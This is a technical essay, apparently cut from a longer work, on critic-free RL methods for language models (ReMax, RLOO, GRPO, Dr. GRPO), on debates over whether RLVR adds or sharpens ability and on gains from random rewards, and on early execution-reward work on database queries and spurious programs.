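RLHF teams mostly used PPO, which trains a critic. The critic is usually about as large as the language model, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute when the model is large. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, point out that PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic. Three methods published between October 2023 and February 2024 removed the critic.

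*ReMax* came first. In it, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued that PPO is more complex than RLHF needs, because generating text is fast, each token leads to exactly one next state, and the reward scores the whole response. They returned to REINFORCE and used the score of the model's greedy response as the baseline.

Ahmadian and colleagues instead used the leave-one-out average, under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO).

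*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a model for mathematics, introduced GRPO in the same month. Unlike RLOO, GRPO includes an output's own reward in the average and divides the difference between the reward and that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under RLOO, each right answer has one right answer among the other seven, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7. Each wrong answer has two right answers among the other seven, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7. GRPO gives the same advantages as in the earlier example with one right answer in four, because the share of right answers is the same.

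| Method | Each right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critical or ReMax, greedy answer right | 0 | −1 |
| Self-critical or ReMax, greedy answer wrong | +1 | 0 |
| RLOO | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

With right-or-wrong rewards and the greedy baseline, the model learns only from sampled answers that score differently from the greedy answer. If the greedy answer is right, for example, the model learns only from its mistakes. The updates are still correct on average, whether the greedy answer is right or wrong. With the group methods, the model learns from all eight answers, and whichever kind is rarer, right or wrong, gets a larger advantage.

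RLOO and GRPO are closer than their formulas suggest. For a group of G outputs, a little algebra shows that:

rᵢ − average of all = (1 − 1/G) × (rᵢ − average of the others)

In the example, subtracting the full average gives +0.75 and −0.25, which are exactly seven-eighths of RLOO's values. Including an output's own reward in the average breaks the condition in the baseline proof, but this only shrinks every update by the same factor, which a slightly larger step size would undo. The important difference is the division by the standard deviation.

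GRPO was first used with a trained reward model, but it is now so closely associated with verifiable rewards that some descriptions merge the two. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), for example, describes GRPO as a method that doesn't need an estimated reward model, which is true of the R1-Zero run but not of *DeepSeekMath*, where GRPO was first used. There, a reward model scored 64 answers to each question. DeepSeek's researchers had trained it on judgments of whether answers were correct, not on human preferences. The share of problems solved rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, which contains competition problems.

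The same report contains indirect evidence that the baseline helps. One of its comparison methods sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, all with equal weight. This is REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. GRPO did better on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it also used graded scores from the reward model, so the baseline may not explain all of the improvement.

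### Descent or rediscovery

The papers' own citations show where each baseline came from, or at least where its authors said it came from.

| Work | Application | Baseline | Earlier work it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennie and colleagues | Captions | Greedy output | REINFORCE, MIXER |
| Kool and colleagues | Routes | Other samples | Mnih and Rezende |
| Luo | Captions | Other samples | Mnih and Rezende, self-critical training |
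| Li and colleagues (ReMax) | RLHF | Greedy output | REINFORCE |
| Ahmadian and colleagues (RLOO) | RLHF | Other samples | Kool and colleagues, Williams |
| *DeepSeekMath* (GRPO) | Mathematics | Whole group, rescaled | PPO |

The leave-one-out average came from work on variational inference, a way of fitting models that have hidden variables, rather than from language generation or human feedback. Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende published it in 2016. Luo credits them but doesn't cite Kool and colleagues, who also name Mnih and Rezende beside the formula in their slides for *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020). Researchers in route planning and captioning therefore appear to have borrowed the idea separately.

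RLOO clearly descends from earlier work. Ahmadian and colleagues credit the estimator to Kool and colleagues, and they cite two 2017 translation papers for treating a whole response as one action. Julia Kreutzer, who led one of those translation papers, also co-wrote the RLOO paper, so the older research on text generation reached RLHF through a shared author as well as through citations.

ReMax is harder to place. The paper says that the method builds on REINFORCE, and an early abstract calls the addition "a new variance-reduction technique". The technique may have been new to RLHF, but Rennie and colleagues had used the same formula for captions seven years earlier. The argument for it also had a precedent, since Gao and colleagues had already based a captioning method on two of the three properties that ReMax exploits: each word leads to exactly one next state, and the reward comes only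 at the end.

GRPO looks like a rediscovery. *DeepSeekMath* starts from PPO as Ouyang and colleagues used it, and gives two reasons for removing the critic. The critic uses a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. The paper adds that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons. It does not cite Williams's 1992 paper, the work of Mnih and Rezende, or that of Rennie, Kool, Li and their colleagues. The missing citations don't prove that DeepSeek's researchers didn't know this work, but the paper presents the group average as a substitute for PPO's critic, not as a known REINFORCE baseline.

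The two routes led to nearly the same algorithm. PPO's clipping limits how far the policy can move while it reuses a batch of samples, but the *DeepSeekMath* run made only one update per batch, so the clipping never took effect. That left REINFORCE with a group baseline, a rescaled advantage and a KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise treats RLOO and GRPO as close relatives that differ mainly in how they apply the KL penalty and whether they clip.

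Historically, the baseline came through human-feedback research, but it could have been developed without it. Luo released code for his method, and anyone using it in 2020 could have replaced CIDEr with an answer checker and computed GRPO's advantage, without the rescaling. RLHF teams did have a motive to make the change, because the algorithm they had adopted used a resource-intensive critic that they wanted to remove, whereas captioning researchers had mostly done without a critic since 2016.

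### Corrections to GRPO's normalization

By 2025, GRPO was the standard choice for reasoning models. Besides dividing by the standard deviation, it divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length in tokens. That year, Zichen Liu and colleagues argued that both divisions bias training and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes them.

Dividing by length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.0058, and each token of the long one gets −0.00058. Wrong answers may therefore grow longer over time. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. When a reasoning model writes more as training goes on, some of the extra length may be an artefact of the formula.

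Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is √(p(1 − p)), and GRPO divides the problem's update by that number.

| Share of attempts that are right | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 25% or 75% | 2.3 |
| 5% or 95% | 4.6 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 |

GRPO gives more weight to very hard and very easy problems than to those the model solves half the time. With large groups, the average update for a problem becomes ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), so GRPO maximizes the average of that function instead of the average success rate. A developer who cares most about problems at the edge of the model's ability might welcome the extra weight on hard ones, though the same weight on nearly solved problems seems less useful. Dr. GRPO goes back to maximizing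 the average success rate. In the example with eight answers, its advantages are +0.75 and −0.25, which are seven-eighths of RLOO's.

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes DAPO, another 2025 variant, which still divides by the standard deviation. DAPO divides the group's total by the number of tokens in the whole group, so tokens in long and short answers count equally. It also keeps only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the three methods through the group's standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

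The standard deviation also affects training when the verifier makes mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculated the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers under GRPO:

gap = J / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the verifier actually gives, and J is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A test suite that passes 90 percent of correct programs and 20 percent of faulty ones has a J of 0.7. In their theory, training improves the model whenever J is positive, and errors mainly slow it down. If J is negative, training makes the model worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and accuracy rose when J was above 0 and fell when it was below, as predicted. Training with a group baseline can therefore work with a fairly unreliable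 verifier, provided it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

Other recent work has returned to the older question of which baseline gives the least noise. The average reward is a natural choice, but it isn't the best one in general, because some outputs move the parameters more than others. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive the optimum. Leaving aside the KL penalty, it is an average of the rewards in which each output counts in proportion to the squared size of its gradient:

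best b = average of (‖∇log π(y | x)‖² × r(y)) / average of ‖∇log π(y | x)‖²

The best baseline can be far from the plain average reward. Suppose a single logit controls whether a model answers correctly, which it does 25 percent of the time. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one, so right answers dominate the weighted average and the best baseline is 0.75. With the plain average of 0.25 as the baseline, the gradient estimate is 0.5625 after a right answer and 0.0625 after a wrong one. With a baseline of 0.75, the estimate equals the true gradient, 0.1875, in both cases.

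A real model has billions of parameters, so no single baseline value can remove all the noise from the gradient. Still, when Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, the weighted baseline gave less noisy gradients and higher accuracy than the standard ones. They also derived a rule that takes larger steps when the gradient estimate is more reliable, and it improved ReMax, RLOO and GRPO. They cite a 2001 paper by Greensmith and colleagues, which predates all three methods, for the principle that a baseline should take gradient size into account.

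## The starting model: why early gains were small and later ones large

REINFORCE and its descendants estimate the gradient from outputs the model has just generated, so they can't directly reinforce an answer it never generates, whatever baseline they use. A model's success rate before reinforcement learning therefore limits how much it can learn from a reward. This could explain why BLEU rewards added less than a point to the scores of strong translation models in the 2010s, while correctness rewards have added tens of points to the mathematics scores of some recent language models.

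### How often a success turns up

Suppose each answer a model gives to a problem is right with probability p. The chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one right answer is:

1 − (1 − p)^16

The chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one success is 56 percent for the stronger model (p = 0.05) and 0.16 percent for the weaker one (p = 0.0001). A run the size of R1-Zero's would give the stronger model about 186,000 groups with a success and the weaker model about 530, or one every 20 steps. The weaker model would need about 8,200 answers per problem to have the same 56 percent chance.

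When success is rare, the gradient is small, so progress would be slow even with unlimited samples. If a single logit controls whether the model succeeds, the derivative of the success probability p with respect to that logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.0475 at p = 0.05 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.0001. With exact gradients and the same small learning rate, a model starting at p = 0.0001 would need about 400 times as many steps to reach a success rate of one half as a model starting at p = 0.05.

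These figures treat each problem separately. In practice, a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on easy problems can raise its success rate on harder ones. The model may gradually learn to produce an answer that it would almost never have sampled at the start. A reward that gives partial credit, such as BLEU, also helps a weak model.

Neither effect was enough for plain REINFORCE to start learning from random parameters, as Ranzato and colleagues found. They used perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, to illustrate the difference that cross-entropy training makes. A random model's perplexity is close to the size of its vocabulary, about 10,000, while one of their trained models had a perplexity of 50. For a ten-word headline, that cuts the effective number of candidates from 10^40 to about 10^17.

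### The dispute over translation

Pretraining gave REINFORCE a usable starting model, but it may also be why the reward made little difference. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a Transformer to translate German into English and then applied REINFORCE with a BLEU reward. The BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they replaced the reward with a constant 1 for every sample, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

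A constant reward shouldn't teach a model anything, because its average gradient is zero. Choshen and colleagues suspected that the gain came from what they called the peakiness effect. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and every sample earns a reward of 1. Nine times in ten, the model samples the more likely word, and that word's logit rises in proportion to 0.1. One time in ten, it samples the other word, and the more likely word's logit falls in proportion to 0.9. These changes cancel on average, but the same context rarely comes up more than a few times during this phase of training a translation model. In most contexts, therefore, only the increase occurs, and words that were already likely become more likely. In the translation experiment, the average entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out they are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

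Choshen and colleagues also simulated how far a reward can raise the probability of a single token. Their simulated model chose from 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The correct token received a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start received 1, and all others received 0. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the correct token the most likely one only if it had started in second place. Minimum risk training showed the same trend. They concluded that a reward is likely to help only when the right token starts among the top two or three. When the real model's first choice was wrong, the right token was outside the top three about half the time.

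Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that this analysis had neglected baselines and the control of exploration. They ran all their reinforcement learning on TED talks but started from two models, one already trained on those talks and the other trained on a different collection of text. The table gives BLEU scores on other talks, for translations produced by beam search with five candidates.

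| Training | Model that knew the talks | Model from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| The same, with slightly less random sampling | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The best gain was about 0.5 points for the model already trained on the talks. For the other model, REINFORCE added up to 4.5 points and minimum risk training added 6.7. The constant reward made the second model's predictions more peaked than any BLEU reward did, but it didn't improve the translations, so peakiness can't explain the gains in this experiment. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that more random sampling moved more of the correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, so a poor starting rank did not always keep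 a correct token from rising.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Both papers found small gains when earlier training had already taught the model what it could learn from the reward, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that every method they tried would fail from a random start. The large gains came from a model that could already sample better translations but did not yet give them a higher probability than worse ones.

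This suggests a second reason for the small early gains, besides weak models. Translation researchers had reference translations, and a model could usually learn more by imitating them than by earning a score for resembling them. In the second column of the table, ordinary fine-tuning on the references would have reached 29.38, higher than any reward-based method. By contrast, a mathematics problem with only a final answer gives the model no working to imitate.

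### Whether RLVR adds ability or sharpens it

A similar dispute began in 2025 over reasoning models. RLVR clearly made them more accurate, but it was unclear whether it taught them new ways to solve problems or only made them use familiar ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these explanations using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model misses even after hundreds of attempts.

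They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual problems. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Researchers had seen a similar reversal in 2018 in work on programs for a simulated robot called Karel.

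For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 percent of its attempts and another in 2 percent. After training, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 percent, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, since 256 attempts give many chances to reach the right number by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning for the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of those 25 problems, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test by luck.

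They also compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, RLOO and ReMax. On new problems from the training benchmark, the trained models' pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256, so the choice of baseline and update rule mattered little here. By contrast, distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k.

Nvidia's ProRL project, also from 2025, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reached the opposite conclusion. On some tasks, the starting model found no correct answer however often the researchers sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats ProRL as the main result opposing Yue and colleagues, but cites more papers that describe RLVR as sharpening. ProRL's starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's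 reasoning by distillation, so the result is stronger evidence about how far long training can go than about raw base models.

In 2026, new experiments made the fall in pass@256 look less decisive. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, pointed out that standard training spends most of its updates on problems that can't improve this measure. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is:

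1 − (7/8)^256

This differs from 1 by about 10^−15. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers the model gives. The overall score may then fall even while the model learns to solve some new problems.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized version of Qwen2.5, for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They gave correct answers a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, so training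 could push the model away from the answers it had tried even when every attempt failed.

This is good evidence that a falling pass@256 doesn't rule out new ability, but weaker evidence that the ability was new. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all of 256 attempts 77 percent of the time, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably solvable, but only rarely. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about behaviours in general, that researchers usually can't tell whether a behaviour was absent from a pretrained model or merely improbable.

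A small number of worked solutions from a teacher can extend the limit of a model's ability further. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Ordinary RLVR lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The alternative method used three rounds, each starting with supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, followed by GRPO. It raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. After the fine-tuning, the reward could strengthen solutions that the model had previously been very unlikely to sample.

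Other evidence is less direct. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the models' final outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that RLVR builds real ability in smaller models and mostly makes sampling more efficient at 32 billion parameters. That conclusion is based on the method's shrinking advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which could have other causes.

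Ordinary RLVR seems mostly to sharpen what a model can already do, but it can add new abilities when training lasts long enough or concentrates on problems at the limit of the model's ability. The distinction matters less in practice, because raising a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in two counts as sharpening, even though to a user the model has gained a new skill.

### Gains from random rewards

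*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a more dramatic version of the constant-reward result in translation. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replaced the correctness reward with worse and worse substitutes, and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
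| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

They cite Choshen and colleagues among earlier evidence that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has. The mechanism can't be quite the same, though, because under GRPO a constant reward gives every answer an advantage of zero and changes nothing. Random coin-flip rewards do produce updates, because answers in the same group get different rewards.

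The researchers' main clue was that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves math problems by writing Python code without running it. It did so in 65 percent of its answers before training and in over 90 percent afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. If those accuracies had stayed the same, the rise to 90 percent would have added only about 8 points, and using code every time would have added about 11. So the switch to code explains at most about half of the 21-point gain from coin-flip rewards.

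Researchers have proposed at least three explanations for the rest:

- The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* blames PPO-style clipping, which GRPO inherits. If clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a fifth, a token at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can never reach it. Random updates may therefore favour behaviour that is already common.
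- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, gives the most striking figure: shown the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, against 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) denies that its own training data were contaminated and emphasizes the strength of the starting model. A model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers for a coin flip to reward.

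Part of the gain may also come from underestimating the base model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models, so training might raise a score partly by teaching the model the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims better reasoning, the trained model should at least outscore the base model with a few examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

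The gains from the substitute rewards were also largely confined to Qwen models. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models usually improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, the substitute rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. So correctness does matter in RLVR, but a large gain on a familiar benchmark may reflect the starting model more than the reward.

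### The modern method on weak models

If weak models were what held RLVR back, the modern method should fail on weak models today. Mao, Yu and colleagues came close to testing this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). They used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining, and trained each copy for 500 steps with reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The copies had the same size and architecture and differed only in how much text they had learned from.

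After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points. After 3,896 billion tokens, the same training raised it by 79.5 points, from 2.5 percent. Random rewards still added only 4.3 points to this later copy. They became effective only in the next phase of training, which used more selective and task-focused data. Five billion tokens into that phase, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, though results varied widely between runs and between later copies. Because the problems were new, contamination can't fully explain the gain.

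A model must succeed occasionally at the start, but models with the same initial success rate can differ greatly in how much they gain from training. Two copies that both began at 3.5 percent reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs with correct rewards. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. The copy from the later phase gained 4.5 points on average from one set of answers and 13.7 from another, while the earlier copy gained 0.6 and 2.9.

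Particular habits may account for some of this difference. For *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the number game Countdown with TinyZero, a small-scale reproduction of R1-Zero. A player combines given numbers to reach a target; for example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 percent.

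Before training, Qwen already did four things more often than Llama:

- checking intermediate results;
- abandoning an approach that wasn't working;
- setting subgoals;
- working backwards from the target.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples that displayed them before applying reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or surpassed Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked just as well. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless text left Llama at about 30 to 35 percent, so extra length alone was not enough.

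The examples came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial chat assistant, so this version of the experiment wasn't independent of human-feedback research. But Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pretraining on mathematical web pages that the researchers selected and processed to emphasize the same habits. That makes it more plausible that a base model could acquire the habits without RLHF if its pretraining data contained enough examples of them.

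A more controlled experiment points to the same limit. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models simple operations, then used reinforcement learning to train the models to combine them. Models that had mastered every operation could still fail to improve if they never sampled a complete solution. After modest supervised training on combinations, they sometimes sampled one, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

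A small model can still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has fewer than a billion parameters, and let it use a search tool to answer questions. The average share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 9.2 percent to between 27.1 and 30.7 percent, depending on the reward. Rewards that gave partial credit worked better than rewarding only exact matches, even when measured by exact matches. GPT-2's largest version had about twice as many parameters, but the Qwen model benefited from several more years of progress in training data and methods.

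### The earliest date at which RLVR could have worked

The translation models of 2015 probably could not have learned multi-step arithmetic from a right-or-wrong reward, judging by the OLMo-2 results. A 7-billion-parameter Transformer pretrained on 34 billion tokens gained almost nothing from such a reward, even though it was far more capable than those small recurrent networks.

By 2020, the necessary computing power was available. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took about twice as much as the OLMo-2 copy that gained 79.5 points. But models trained with the same amount of computation can differ in ability. OLMo-2's data were newer and may have contained more worked mathematics and code. GPT-3 could also handle only about 2,000 tokens at a time, which would have ruled out the very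 long reasoning of later models.

RLVR could probably have produced clear gains on short arithmetic problems with the best models of 2020 to 2022. Long reasoning of the R1-Zero kind was probably not possible until 2023 or 2024, close to the date that Lambert's sources suggest. Gandhi and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train language models on verifiable problems worked, but the gains stopped after a few rounds. We would expect this if the starting models had some correct solutions to reinforce but few of the habits that make longer reasoning useful. Reinforcement learning on GPT-3 itself, or on a model trained only on text from before 2021, would be a better test than any of these comparisons.

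The date also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens, OLMo-2 could reach 97.5 percent on multiple-choice questions that required looking up one or two invented facts, but only 8.5 percent on the arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning could work on tasks with short answers and few steps much earlier than on mathematics, and by 2017 researchers were already using it on one such task, writing database queries.

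## Rewards from running programs: database queries, puzzles and unit tests

A database query is a short program, so a computer can run it and reward the model if the result matches a known answer. This kind of reward is the closest early equivalent of those used for reasoning models today, and researchers had it working before Christiano and colleagues published their paper on human comparisons.

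### Answering questions by writing queries

In *Neural Symbolic Machines*, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2016) trained a network to answer questions such as "who plays Meg in Family Guy" from Freebase, a database with 82 million nodes and 417 million links. The network wrote a short program in a simple language based on Lisp, and an interpreter ran the program on the database to get the answer. The training data contained about 3,100 questions with their answers but no programs to imitate, so the network had to find working programs by trial and error.

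The reward came only when the program was complete. The reward was the F1 score, which combines the share of returned items that are right with the share of right items that the program returns. For a question with one right answer, a program that returns only that answer scores 1, and one that also returns a wrong answer scores 0.67.

This setup already resembles RLVR, in that a model writes text token by token, a program checks the result, and REINFORCE with a baseline updates the model. It mainly lacked a pretrained language model. The network's hidden state had only 50 numbers, and the researchers trained it on CPUs because GPUs weren't significantly faster. The interpreter partly made up for this weakness by listing the valid tokens at each step, which cut the number of choices from about 23,000 to fewer than 100 on average.

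Even with that help, REINFORCE alone did poorly, with an average F1 of 47.8 percent on validation questions. At the start of training, programs that earned a reward had tiny probabilities, so they rarely appeared among the candidates. Liang and colleagues therefore added a procedure they called iterative maximum likelihood:

1. For each question, use beam search to find 100 candidate programs, and run them all.
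2. Keep the program with the highest reward found so far, preferring shorter ones.
3. Train the network to imitate the programs it kept, for 20 passes through the data.
4. Search again with the improved network, and repeat until the results stop improving, usually after five to eight rounds.

This procedure reached 60.1 percent on its own. The best method reached 67.2 percent. It used REINFORCE, but always included the best program found so far among the candidates and gave it a probability of at least 0.1. On the test questions it scored 69.0 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for the best earlier system trained on answers alone. That earlier system reached 71.7 percent when it was also trained on queries written by people.

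A year later, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, applied REINFORCE to SQL, the standard language for database queries. Xiong and Socher also worked on the summarization paper by Paulus and colleagues, so they were trying both overlap rewards and execution rewards in the same year. *Seq2SQL* had a large set of reference queries to imitate, but imitation can penalize correct queries. For the question "which males are older than 18", a query can test either age or sex first. Both orders return the same people, but cross-entropy penalizes the one that differs from the reference.

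The reward didn't depend on the order of the conditions that filter the rows. A query that wasn't valid SQL earned −2, a valid query with the wrong result earned −1, and a query with the right result earned +1. The reward trained only the part of the model that writes those conditions, and only after supervised training. Changes to the network's design had raised the share of queries with the right result from 35.9 to 57.1 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 59.4 percent.

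The benefit looked even smaller when other researchers avoided the ordering problem. SQLNet, a system from the same year whose paper's title ends "without reinforcement learning", reached 68.0 percent. *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021) attributes the limited gain from reinforcement learning on this task to unnecessarily treating the query as an ordered sequence. As in translation, a reward added little when the model already had good references to imitate.

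### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Checking only the result can give the full reward to a program that is right by coincidence. If a person was born and died in the same city, a program that looks up the place of birth correctly answers a question about the place of death. Researchers call this a spurious program. A model that learns from it will give wrong answers about people who died outside the city where they were born.

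*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that read instructions, such as one to move a man in a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue, and wrote programs that rearranged a row of figures. The reward was 1 if the final arrangement was right and 0 otherwise, so a spurious program, one that didn't follow the instruction, could still earn it. In one example, the program "move the person in the red shirt to position 1" produced the right arrangement without using anything in the instruction. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example led to the right result, and almost all of them were spurious.

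Spurious programs distort the search because many of them are short, and an untrained model is much more likely to sample short programs than long ones. The model finds them first, and training then makes it sample them even more often. They also dominate the gradient, because REINFORCE weights each successful program by its current probability. A correct program that starts with a much lower probability may therefore never catch up.

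Suppose only two programs earn a reward for an instruction. The model gives the spurious one a probability of 0.1 and the correct one 0.001. The table shows how much weight each program gets in the update under four rules that Guu and colleagues compared.

| Rule | Spurious program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The same, partly evened out (β = 0.25) | 0.76 | 0.24 |
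| The same, fully evened out (β = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Maximum marginal likelihood maximizes the logarithm of the total probability of all the programs that give the right result. If that total is p, the gradient of its logarithm is ∇p / p, while the gradient of the average reward, which REINFORCE maximizes, is ∇p. GRPO divides ∇p by √(p(1 − p)), or roughly √p when success is rare. It therefore gives more weight than REINFORCE to problems that the model rarely solves, but less than maximum marginal likelihood does.

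The last two rules raise each weight to the power β and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Guu and colleagues combined this with a beam search that sometimes picked a continuation at random, which made the search depend less on the model's early preferences. On the hardest of their three sets of instructions, accuracy after five instructions was 46.2 percent, compared with 33.9 percent for REINFORCE and 32.5 percent for maximum marginal likelihood with ordinary beam search. On another set, the new method was no better than REINFORCE, and no single value of β was best on all three sets.

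Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, tried a different repair, known as MAPO. It stores every successful program it finds and splits the average reward into two parts:

average reward = w × (average inside the memory) + (1 − w) × (average outside it)

Here w is the total probability that the current model gives to the stored programs. The split leaves the objective unchanged, but the software can calculate the first part exactly or sample it separately, which makes the gradient less noisy. MAPO also sets a minimum for w. If the stored programs have a total probability of 0.001, ordinary sampling would produce one of them about once in 1,000 attempts. A minimum of 0.1 would give them a tenth of the weight in every update. This biases the gradient early in training, but the bias disappears once the model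 gives the stored programs a total probability of at least the minimum.

While filling the memory, MAPO records the programs it has tried so that it never tries the same one twice. The table gives validation accuracy on two sets of questions about Wikipedia tables. Zhong and colleagues built the second set for Seq2SQL, but here the models were trained with the answers but not the queries.

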